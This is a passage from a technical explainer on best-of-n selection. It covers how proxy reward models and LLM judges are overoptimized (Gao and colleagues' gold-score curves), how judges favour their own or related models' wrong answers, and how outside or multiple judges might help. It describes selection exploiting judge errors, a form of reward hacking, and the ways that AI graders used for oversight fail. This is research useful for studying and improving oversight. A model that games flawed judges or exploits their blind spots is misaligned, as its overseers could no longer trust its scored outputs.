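| Standard correct answer | 35% | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Unusual, excellent answer | 4% | 2 | 2 | −0.8 | −5.0 |
| Rare bad answer | 1% | −2 | 3 | −1.0 | −7.0 |
| **Winner's value, 10 draws** | | | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| **Winner's value, 100 draws** | | | −0.54 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

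Without the bonus, best-of-n selects the rare bad answer from most large pools. With a moderate bonus, it selects the standard correct answer instead, but it almost never selects the excellent one, although a perfect judge would reach a value of 1.98 with 100 draws. With a strong bonus, it selects the common mistake almost every time, and the result is worse than a single draw, which has a value of 0.41.

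A familiarity bonus can therefore be a useful safeguard when the generator's usual answer is right and the dangerous answers are unusual. When the usual answer is wrong, neither the n-fold bound nor a limit on KL divergence gives much protection. In the example, the common mistake displaces every other answer once its probability rises by a factor of only 1.67.

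## What do measured overoptimization curves show?

Measuring overoptimization with human ratings is expensive, because the differences between nearby values of n are small and each one takes many ratings to detect. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model instead of human raters. The scores from this model, called gold scores, rose and then fell as n grew, and later work on best-of-n often starts from these curves. But several kinds of error can produce that shape. Experiments that check the selected responses against known correct answers give firmer evidence about the cause.

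### A reward model in place of human raters

All the models in the experiment came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The generator had 1.2 billion parameters and had been fine-tuned on human-written answers to instructions. The gold model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. It scored pairs of the generator's answers to the same prompt and always labeled the higher-scoring answer as better. The researchers used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest to test them.

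Each proxy then served as the judge in best-of-n, and the gold model scored the winners. The researchers shifted the scores so that the generator's average answer scored 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 means half a standard deviation better than the generator's average answer.

Larger proxies and more training data both gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing, whatever their size. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693, and training on 2,000 comparisons lowered it only to 0.686. Repeating the same data didn't help much. Four passes over those comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

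### The fitted curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues found that one formula described the average gold score for every proxy:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β are constants fitted separately to each proxy. The first term is a steady gain, and the second is a loss that grows faster.

The square root of the KL divergence is a natural scale for this purpose. If true values lie between 0 and R_max, no selection method can raise their average by more than R_max · √(KL/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives this bound from Pinsker's inequality. The jointly normal case is also nearly linear on this scale, because m_n stays between 1.28 and 1.36 times d for every n from 2 to 60,000. A jointly normal judge would therefore have a β close to zero.

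The slope of the fitted curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at

d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

The maximum occurs at d = α/(2β), which a caption in the paper incorrectly gives as the maximum score. The curve returns to its starting value of 0 at d = α/β, which is twice the d of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence.

The number of draws n for a given d satisfies log n − (n − 1)/n = d², so n is roughly e^(d² + 1). The table converts d to n for some illustrative values of β, with α = 0.8.

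| β | d at the peak | Draws at the peak | Gold score at the peak | Draws at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.0 | 6 | 0.40 | 147 |
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 34 | 0.64 | 76,000 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | 147 | 0.80 | 24 million |
| 0.16 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.00 | 200 billion |

The best n is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.16 raises the best n almost tenfold but the peak score by only a quarter. The curve is flat near its peak, so a poor choice of n lowers the gold score only slightly. With β = 0.20, 16 draws give a gold score of 0.72 and 1,000 draws give 0.76, compared with 0.80 at the best n.

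Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their best-of-n results well up to n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10. The fitted α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. The researchers could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, which rose almost linearly with d, curving slightly downward.

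They repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to produce answers that the proxy scores highly. The gold score again rose and then fell, but the best-fitting formula was d(α − β log d), and both the rise and the fall happened at much larger KL divergences. The two methods looked more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL divergence is therefore useful for comparing different amounts of best-of-n selection, but a poor way to compare best-of-n with another method.

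### Several kinds of error can bend the curve

Gao and colleagues link α and β to two forms of Goodhart's law. Regressional Goodhart makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, so they interpret the gap between the proxy's slope and α as the regressional loss. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. As selection gets stronger, the selected responses look less like the proxy's training data, and the proxy's scores become less reliable.

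This reading is plausible, but the curves alone can't confirm it. The coefficient α measures how much of the possible gain is lost, but not whether the proxy's errors are independent of the gold score. For example, suppose the gold score has a standard deviation of 1 and is jointly normal with each of two proxies' errors. The first proxy's errors are independent of the gold score and have a standard deviation of 1.73. The second proxy's errors are smaller, with a standard deviation of 1, but their correlation with the gold score is −0.5. Both proxies achieve exactly half of a perfect judge's gain at every n, so their gold curves are identical. The second proxy's scores vary half as much, but Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preferences, which would remove that difference.

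The bend is also ambiguous because independent heavy-tailed errors can produce it, although independent normal errors cannot. In the earlier example with t-distributed errors, the curve d(α − βd) with α = 1.18 and β = 0.42 passes within 0.07 of the winner's true value at 4, 16, 100 and 1,000 draws. Someone who measured only up to 1,000 draws could easily take this for the pattern Gao and colleagues found.

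The two curves separate with more draws. At 60,000 draws, the fitted curve predicts −0.5, but the true value in the example is about 0.09 because it levels off towards the generator's average. Gao and colleagues' formula remained accurate up to 60,000 draws. This is evidence against independent errors of this kind in any proxy whose gold score peaked as early as in the example. If the peak came near 1,000 draws or later, the data would not extend far enough beyond it to distinguish the two explanations.

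Kwa and colleagues inferred from the light tails of open reward models that the errors in this experiment probably depended on quality. They suggest that the answers with the largest errors may have features that the proxy rewards but that make an answer worse.

But the theorem behind this inference applies only in the limit of extreme selection. Before that limit, the true value can fall for a while even when errors are light-tailed and independent. Suppose true values are standard normal and the judge scores 99% of answers exactly but adds 5 points to the other 1%, chosen at random. The winner's true value rises to about 1.5 with 25 draws, then falls to about 0.85 between 200 and 250 draws, where the pool usually contains only a few answers with the bonus and one of them nearly always wins. An experiment that stopped there would show an ordinary overoptimization curve. With more draws,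 the judge can choose among many answers with the bonus, and the true value recovers to 1.5 at 1,000 draws and 2.5 at 10,000.

A gold score clearly below its starting value of 0 would be much stronger evidence, because independent errors never make the winner worse on average than a single draw.

In the fitted formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence of the peak. A curve can therefore return to 0 within 60,000 draws only if it peaks by about 32 draws, and within 1,000 draws only if it peaks by about 11. Gao and colleagues describe gold scores that rise and later decrease, but a decrease alone does not show that the gain returned to 0.

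Their formula would imply dependence if it held indefinitely, because it eventually falls below 0 for any positive β. They write that β leads to an unbounded loss in the limit. But the formula can't hold indefinitely if the true value has a lowest possible level, as accuracy does. Pinsker's inequality limits both gains and losses to R_max · √(KL/2), while the formula's loss grows with the KL divergence itself. A prediction that the gain will disappear after 24 million draws is therefore weak evidence about the errors.

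### What a gold model from the same family misses

Gao and colleagues measured the difference between the proxy's and the gold model's scores. If both models overrate the same answer by the same amount, the measured error is zero. Such shared errors are likely in this experiment because the proxies were trained on the gold model's preferences and had the same architecture.

In the earlier word problem, where the judge treated minutes as hours, the winner's true value peaked at two draws and then declined. A gold model that made the same mistake would give the same scores as the judge, so the winner's measured value would rise steadily from 7 towards 9, hiding the decline.

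One of the paper's samples suggests that this can happen. The judge, a proxy with 12 million parameters, scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the table shows some of the winners.

| Draws | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
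| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model penalizes the proxy's mistake at 100 draws, but it also scores the pothole answer slightly higher than "A sponge", the standard solution. Judged by gold score, 30,000 draws would look best on this prompt, even though ten draws had already found the right answer. This is only one riddle, and the paper includes it to show that single prompts don't follow the smooth average curve. But on this riddle, the proxy and the gold model both score a wrong answer above the right one.

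Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people want, and they give the correlation between reward models as one reason the results might not carry over to real use. Errors that the proxy and gold models share would usually make best-of-n look safer than it is. The experiment also can't show whether a judge from a different family would do better, because every proxy came from the same family as the generator.

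### A larger generator barely moved the peak

If the judge's errors depend on what the generator produces, changing the generator should change the curve. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter generator with one of 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger generator wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it. But the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

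This is evidence against the idea that a more capable generator finds the judge's weak points sooner. But the comparison included only two generators, which came from the same family and were trained on the same human-written answers. They may have made similar kinds of mistakes, with the larger one making fewer. Equal KL divergence is also an imprecise guide to which n to use, because a difference of 0.5 between two peaks corresponds to a factor of roughly 1.6 in the number of draws.

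Generators from different developers can differ much more. For example, the reward model discussed earlier selected well among Llama 3 8B's Python programs but badly among Claude 3 Haiku's. The kinds of mistakes a generator makes may therefore matter more than its size.

### Curves scored against known answers

Mathematics and multiple-choice questions allow a direct test, because a program can compare each winner with the correct answer. The measurement then doesn't depend on a gold model, which could make mistakes.

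Huang and colleagues generated about 20,000 answers per question and simulated best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. Their four judges were open reward models with 1.4 billion to about 8 billion parameters. The table shows how accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, changed from one draw to 8,192. The changes are relative, so a fall from 80% to 76% would appear as −5%.

| Generator | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | Armo-RM |
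|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +1.2% | +5.7% | +5.9% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +11.5% | +27.4% | +30.5% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |

With OASST, the smallest judge, accuracy first rose and then fell below its starting value. All four final results are more than two standard errors below the accuracy of a single draw. Independent errors can't cause such a drop, however heavy their tails. The drop therefore shows, as a rise and fall alone would not, that OASST's errors depend on whether an answer is correct for at least some problems.

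The other three judges ended above a single draw with every generator, and also did so on harder mathematics problems and on college mathematics and chemistry questions. OASST ended below a single draw in nine of the eleven combinations of generator and test, but outside GSM8K only one of these losses was clearly larger than chance, a 20% relative fall for Mistral-7B on the harder mathematics problems.

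In this table, the judge determined whether best-of-n helped or hurt, and the generator affected only how much. Mistral-7B lost the most with the weakest judge and gained the most with the other three. Part of the reason may be that the same change in the number of correct answers is proportionally larger when a generator starts with low accuracy. The generator mattered less here than for the Python programs.

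A curve can end above the accuracy of a single draw and still have peaked higher earlier, but in some combinations accuracy never noticeably fell. To see why, Huang and colleagues looked at the scores for one GSM8K problem. Armo-RM gave its highest score to a right answer, so best-of-n would always choose correctly from a large enough pool.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found larger falls, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, an OpenAssistant reward model as the judge, and up to 512 draws.

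| Test | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at 512 draws |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Independent errors could explain the fall on BIG-Bench Hard only if a single draw was right at most 1.7% of the time and selection raised accuracy tenfold before losing the whole gain. It is much more likely that the judge favoured wrong answers.

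In this experiment, the judge often gave high scores to long, step-by-step answers that ignored the required format for the final result, whether or not the reasoning was right. On one GSM8K problem, it ranked a wrong answer of this kind first out of 1,000, and on another it ranked a short, correct and properly formatted answer 976th. Because the test also required that format, some of the measured fall may reflect bad formatting rather than bad reasoning. The judge's errors still depend on quality as the test defines it, but a stricter prompt or a more tolerant answer checker might reduce the harm.

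Newer training did not remove the problem for small judges. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues also tested two reward models from the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series, with about 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters. With both, accuracy rose and then fell, and the older OpenAssistant model outperformed them.

Accuracy peaked at anywhere from a single draw to about 512 in the tests that earlier sections described, so a limit on n that works for one judge and task may be far too high or too low for another.

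Most requests to a chatbot have no verified answer. Huang and colleagues also ran a test on 128 such requests, using GPT-4o-mini to decide whether the winner was better than the generator's ordinary answers. This test has the same weakness as the gold model, because it misses any mistake that GPT-4o-mini shares with the judge. The verified curves from Huang and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues come from generators with at most 7 billion parameters and judges with at most about 8 billion. They show that harmful dependence occurs in real judges, but not how common it is among the much larger models now in use.

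## Do judges share the errors of the models they grade?

Language models often share errors with the models they grade, most of all when they grade their own answers. In several experiments, they accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers. But part of this leniency also applies to their own right answers, and that part has little effect on best-of-n because it compares answers from a single generator.

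### Three causes that look alike

When a judge accepts most of a generator's wrong answers, there are at least three possible reasons, and they have different consequences for selection.

The judge may be lenient towards every generator. This doesn't affect best-of-n if the judge still scores right answers higher than wrong ones, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Leniency makes selection worse when the judge returns only a verdict of correct or incorrect, because most candidates then tie and the choice among them is random.

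The judge may give higher scores to text in its own style. When all the candidates come from one generator, this mostly shifts their scores for a given prompt by the same amount, although some candidates may be more typical of the style than others and so gain more.

The judge may fail on the same problems as the generator. If it can't tell which answer is right, selection is no better than a random pick. If it makes the same mistake as the generator (a shared error), it scores the wrong answer above the right one.

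### Six models judge the same wrong answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, separated a judge's general leniency from any extra leniency towards its own errors. They tested six small open-weight models that read images and text on questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions, then all six judged every wrong answer without knowing which model had written it. This produced 122,364 judgments of 20,394 wrong answers.

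The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model, which in outline is

log odds of acceptance = judge + generator + dataset + own error + random effects.

The odds of acceptance are the probability of accepting an answer divided by the probability of rejecting it. The judge term measures how lenient each judge is overall, and the generator term measures how convincing each model's errors are to all judges. The random effects allow for differences between questions and between answers, and for a judge being unusually lenient on a particular question. The own-error term measures how much the odds still differ when a judge grades its own mistake, after accounting for the other terms.

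All six judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. The odds ratios in the table divide the odds that a judge accepts its own wrong answer by the odds that it accepts another model's. If a judge accepts half of other models' wrong answers, a ratio of 2.32 means it accepts about 70% of its own, and a ratio of 8.53 means about 90%.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own errors | Extra acceptance of own wrong answers (points) | Extra acceptance of own right answers (points) |
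|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36.0 | 10.0 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 5.8 | 12.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13.0 | 14.0 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 18.7 | 4.8 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18.1 | 8.1 |

The last two columns come from a second experiment with 1,200 answers, half of them right. Jin and colleagues used it to test whether the judges simply favored their own answers, right or wrong. To a large extent they did. On average, a judge accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right answers.

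The difference of 7.1 points matters more for best-of-n than the odds ratios, because it means that judges separated right answers from wrong ones less well when the answers were their own. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 12.0 points, so the average effect is probably real, but it varies between judges, and Gemma-4-E4B accounts for much of it. MedGemma-1.5-4B has the largest odds ratio in the first experiment, yet in the second it favoured its own right answers as much as its own wrong ones. When the effect is measured in odds instead of percentage points, four of the six judges favoured their own right answers slightly more than their wrong ones, and none of the six differences was statistically clear.

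The experiment also doesn't reproduce a best-of-n pool, because each model gave one answer per question, so a judge's own right and wrong answers belonged to different questions. The judges were also poor at this task in general. When grading their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones, and their average accuracy was about 56% with right and wrong answers weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

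A study of much stronger models shows why the generator term is needed. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps, and the same three models then checked them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so this may be because Gemini's mistakes were harder to spot rather than because Gemini is blind to its own errors. Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes were the easiest for all three judges to catch, including Claude itself. Differences in general leniency had a much larger effect than any of these. GPT-5 caught 79% of all wrong steps, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 44%, and Llama-3.3-70B caught only 10% because it accepted nearly everything.

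Pandit and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. The medical judges likewise judged correct work more favorably when it was their own.

### Checking an answer by solving the problem again

A judge can check an answer by solving the problem itself and comparing the results. This works badly if the judge and the generator reach the same wrong answer. Jin and colleagues had their models answer again without seeing their earlier attempt, so the models could not simply agree with it. Of 1,503 wrong answers, about 76% were followed by the same error or one compatible with it, and only 8% by a correct answer.

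A simple model shows why this matters for best-of-n. Suppose the judge solves each question once, gives 1 point to candidates that match its own answer and 0 to the rest, and breaks ties at random. The generator is right with probability p on each draw, and the judge is right on a share a of the questions. On the questions that the judge gets wrong, the generator produces the judge's wrong answer with probability q. Then

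accuracy = a · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) + (1 − a) · p · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹.

The table sets both p and a to 60%, so all three judges are equally accurate.

| Draws | q = 0 | q = 20% | q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| 4 | 82% | 71% | 64% |
| 16 | 84% | 61% | 60% |
| Limit | 84% | 60% | 60% |

If the generator never makes the judge's mistakes, a mistaken judge gives every candidate 0, and a random pick among them is still right 60% of the time. If the generator does make the same mistakes, a large pool almost certainly contains the judge's wrong answer, and the judge selects it. Accuracy falls back to the judge's own accuracy of 60%. The last column also describes a model that grades itself on questions with only one possible wrong answer. Such a model gains a little from two or three draws and nothing from a large pool.

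*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines judges of this kind on HELM, a public collection of test results, by grading models against another model's answers instead of the correct ones. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The reason is simple arithmetic:

judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(same wrong answer) − P(model right, judge wrong).

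A weak model is rarely right where a stronger judge is wrong, so most of the judge's grading errors come from wrong answers that both models share. A model stronger than the judge is often right where the judge is wrong, and the judge marks those correct answers as mistakes.

Models fail on the same questions much more often than they give the same wrong answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how often every model in a panel of models from different developers gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. The rate was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3% on graduate science questions, 4% on olympiad problems and 14% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Wrong answers are more likely to coincide by chance on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, than in open-ended mathematics, where many more wrong answers are possible.

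The errors of judges from different developers are not fully independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. If two judges each err on 20% of items, a correlation of 0.21 means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 37% of the time. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different developers.

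*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors when grading against a rubric. It credits similar findings across providers to *Correlated Errors* and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), the latter of which also introduces a measure of the similarity between models. The correlation may come from shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters. If the reference grades are doubtful, good judges can all depart from them in the same direction, which would look like a shared error.

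### Judges from the same family and from other families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of generators and judges in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks, from school mathematics and Sudoku to factual questions. Each judge reasoned step by step and then labelled an answer correct or incorrect. They compared how models judged their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families.

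They measured how much a judge would help if the generator kept answering until the judge accepted an answer. With unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches the share of accepted answers that are right, so

gain = p · t/(p · t + (1 − p) · f) − p,

where p is the generator's accuracy, t is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. To check that this formula predicts real gains, the researchers ran the procedure with up to ten attempts on all 144 pairings of 12 models.

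Among the stronger reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, judges helped generators from other families most, helped their own family less, and gave almost no gain on their own answers. Judges that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

Lu and colleagues then asked whether similarity explained the pattern. They measured how close each generator's solutions were to each judge's, using numerical representations of the solutions' meaning. The more similar the two models, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Across families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear relation. A second measure, based on how probable the judge found the generator's text, gave similar results, with a slope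 of −0.18 for the gain across families and +0.04 within them.

This supports the idea that a judge should differ from its generator, but the results don't transfer directly to best-of-n. A judge's overall leniency matters when a system accepts the first answer that passes, but not when it chooses the answer with the highest score. Suppose half of the answers are right, and the judge's scores are normal with standard deviation 1, averaging 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If the judge accepts everything above 0.5, 69% of the accepted answers are right, up from 50% without a judge. If the judge also adds 1 point to every answer because of the generator's style, it accepts far more wrong answers, and only 57% of the accepted answers are right. Best-of-n would make the same choices with or without the extra point.

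Differences in ability may also contribute. When a strong model judges other families, many of the generators are weaker and fail on problems it can solve, an advantage it never has when judging itself. Similarity may partly reflect ability too, because two models that usually solve a problem correctly tend to write similar solutions, and a generator that is already accurate has less to gain.

Some of the families also overlapped. The DeepSeek family consisted of Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers counted the base and trained versions of a model as different families. Some judges from "other" families were therefore closely related to the generator, which probably made the advantage of an outside judge look smaller than it is.

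Reasoning training may create shared errors. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks its work while answering removes the mistakes it can detect. The mistakes that remain are mostly ones it can't, so a second check by the same model adds little. In both Qwen families, reasoning training made models better at solving problems and at judging other families' answers, but worse at judging their own.

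Judges helped more with mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than with factual questions. Checking a completed Sudoku takes much less work than solving it, but checking a fact requires the same knowledge as stating it. A judge that lacks that knowledge tends to miss errors.

Whether a judge makes a particular error can sometimes depend more on its ability than on its model family. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) reports that on some multiple-choice questions about videos, a weak judge, Phi-3.5, favoured option A more often than A was correct. Qwen3.5-27B did not have this bias when it judged its own answers, and capable judges from other families showed little of it.

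### Familiar text and checkable instructions

Judges may favour answers from their own model family because that text is familiar to them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) measured this preference in four open-weight families on open-ended prompts. The estimated preference shrank by 61% once the analysis accounted for how predictable the text was. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because the analysis compared statistical models and did not change the text. It also used only the first 400 characters of each answer.

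If familiarity is the cause, it could affect best-of-n even though all the candidates come from one generator, because some candidates are more predictable than others. The judge's error would then act like the familiarity bonus discussed earlier. *Who Judges Matters* has no data on this because it compares text from different models.

Self-preference may be much weaker when a task has clear rules. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models resist corrections to their own writing. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing everything in capitals or including a certain word. For each of 85 drafts that broke an instruction, they found an edit that the program confirmed as a fix. The model that wrote the draft and a model from another family then each decided whether to accept the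 edit.

Models rejected 15.3% of the fixes to their own drafts, and other models rejected 20.4%. This 5.1-point difference is the opposite of what self-preference would predict, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more. An earlier test with two models and 27 drafts found no difference.

This is good evidence against a large effect on such tasks, but the outside models differed greatly in strictness, which complicates the comparison. They rejected only 9% of the fixes to GPT-4o-mini's drafts but 44% of the fixes to Llama-3.3-70B's, while each model rejected between 14% and 18% of the fixes to its own drafts. A strict outside model could hide some self-preference, the problem that the judge term in the medical study was meant to solve. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.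 Deciding on one edit also differs from choosing among several complete answers, and models are unlikely to share a misconception about whether a text is in capitals.

A model's grades of its own answers can also be informative. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, had five small models answer multiple-choice questions and then estimate whether each answer was correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer higher confidence in 89% of pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Confidence based on the average probability of the words in the answer was higher for the right answer in only 56% of pairs.

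On TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, the same model reached only 67%. TinyLlama fell to 36%, so it usually gave its wrong answers higher confidence than its right ones. This contrast fits with shared errors. A model can often detect a slip in its reasoning, but a misconception that leads it to a wrong answer will also affect its check of that answer. These scores are limited evidence about best-of-n because they compare right and wrong answers to different questions. A model's confidence may separate the questions that are easy for it from the hard ones without identifying the best of several answers to the same question.

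### Telling apart the answers to one prompt

This distinction explains GPT-5's weak selection in the 5,000-prompt study described earlier. Landesberg repeated that comparison with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
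| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Every judge's overall agreement was higher than its agreement within prompts, which is the relevant measure. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini swapped ranks when agreement was measured within prompts, although Claude still captured slightly more of the gain.

Llama-3.3-70B was the worst judge. It had written three of the four answers in each pool, and a larger Llama model had written the fourth. Own-error dependence would produce this result, but Llama-3.3-70B could equally be a weaker judge in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written none of the answers, did only slightly better.

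The set of answers used to test a judge can also exaggerate its usefulness. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it had become no better at choosing among the ordinary answers. In a small pilot with 24 prompts, all the answers to a prompt came from one generator, as they do in ordinary best-of-n. The overall correlation was 0.70, yet the judge picked the best of four answers 27% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick, and captured 2% of the possible gain.

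A weak correlation within prompts doesn't prove shared errors, because GPT-5's many tied scores can explain part of the loss. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers directly, it captured 61% of the possible gain, up from 21% when it scored each answer separately. Some of those pairs were easy, and the advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates and a limited budget. Still, the improvement shows that the judge could detect differences that its scores didn't reflect.

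Choosing among many candidates is also harder than comparing two, even without shared errors. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) finds that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking out a verified attempt when it was grouped with four to seven flawed ones than when it was paired with one.

Repeating the judgment can remove noise, but it leaves consistent mistakes in place. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, choose among 128 of their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. For each pair of a right and a wrong solution, they estimated the probability r that the model ranked the wrong one higher, and split it as

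r = r² + r(1 − r).

If a model misranks a pair with probability r, its squared bias on that pair is r² and its variance is r(1 − r). When r is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09. Averaging many judgments removes the variance but leaves the bias, so the averaged judgment will misrank this pair nearly every time.

Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would make up 91–99% of the ranking error as the models spent more computation on judging. Even their best method chose a right solution about 14 percentage points less often than the pool contained one. The models' mistakes about their own answers persist, but they need not favour wrong answers overall. In the terms used earlier, X can be a fixed number for each answer and still be independent of V. The experiment also had no outside judge, so it can't show whether another model would make the same mistakes.

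Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each problem and then score them. On most tests, choosing the highest-scoring solution was less accurate than taking the most common final answer among the 12. Self-judging got 62.2% of olympiad problems right against 65.4% for the majority vote, and 26.3% of graduate science questions against 33.3%. A majority vote also inherits the generator's common mistakes, and self-judging added no useful information beyond the vote in these tests. These results don't show that self-judging is worse than a single draw, and NVIDIA's model, mentioned at the start, scored several points higher when it checked its own parallel attempts.

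### No direct test of the turnover point

None of these experiments measures how best-of-n accuracy changes with n for judges from the generator's own family and for judges from other families, and no such experiment appears to have been published. The claim that accuracy starts to fall at a smaller n when the judge shares the generator's errors is therefore an inference from the measured leniency of models towards their own errors and from models of selection, such as the bonus model and the table of re-solving judges above.

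Lu and colleagues come closest, since they tested same-family and other-family judges with different numbers of attempts. But their procedure accepts the first answer that passes. On a single prompt, allowing more attempts moves accuracy steadily towards the share of accepted answers that are right, so accuracy can't rise and then fall. In best-of-n it can, because a wrong answer with a higher score can replace a right one found earlier.

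A direct test would draw hundreds of answers to each question from one generator, check them against known solutions, and have several judges score the same answers, some related to the generator and some not. The judges would need similar accuracy on other models' answers, since otherwise a weak related judge would do worse than a strong unrelated one for reasons other than shared errors. The test would also need to cover factual questions and misconceptions as well as mathematics, because different models seldom give the same wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

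Such a test might show that model family only roughly predicts whether a judge shares a generator's errors, since a judge can miss a generator's typical mistakes without being related to it. Eurus-RM-7B, which selected so badly among Claude 3 Haiku's Python programs, did not come from Claude's developer.

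## Do other judges, several judges or more cautious selection remove the problem?

Developers can replace the judge, average several judges' scores, check answers with an outside program, or select less aggressively. Each remedy reduces some of the judge's errors but leaves others. Mistakes that the generator makes often and every judge misses are the hardest to remove.

### A judge from another family

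An unrelated judge may share fewer of the generator's mistakes, but it may also grade that generator's answers less accurately in other ways. The two effects can be compared directly when the true values and the judge's errors are jointly normal. If a related judge's errors vary as much as the true values and have a correlation of −0.3 with them, an unrelated judge with independent errors achieves the same gain when its errors are 36% larger than the related judge's.

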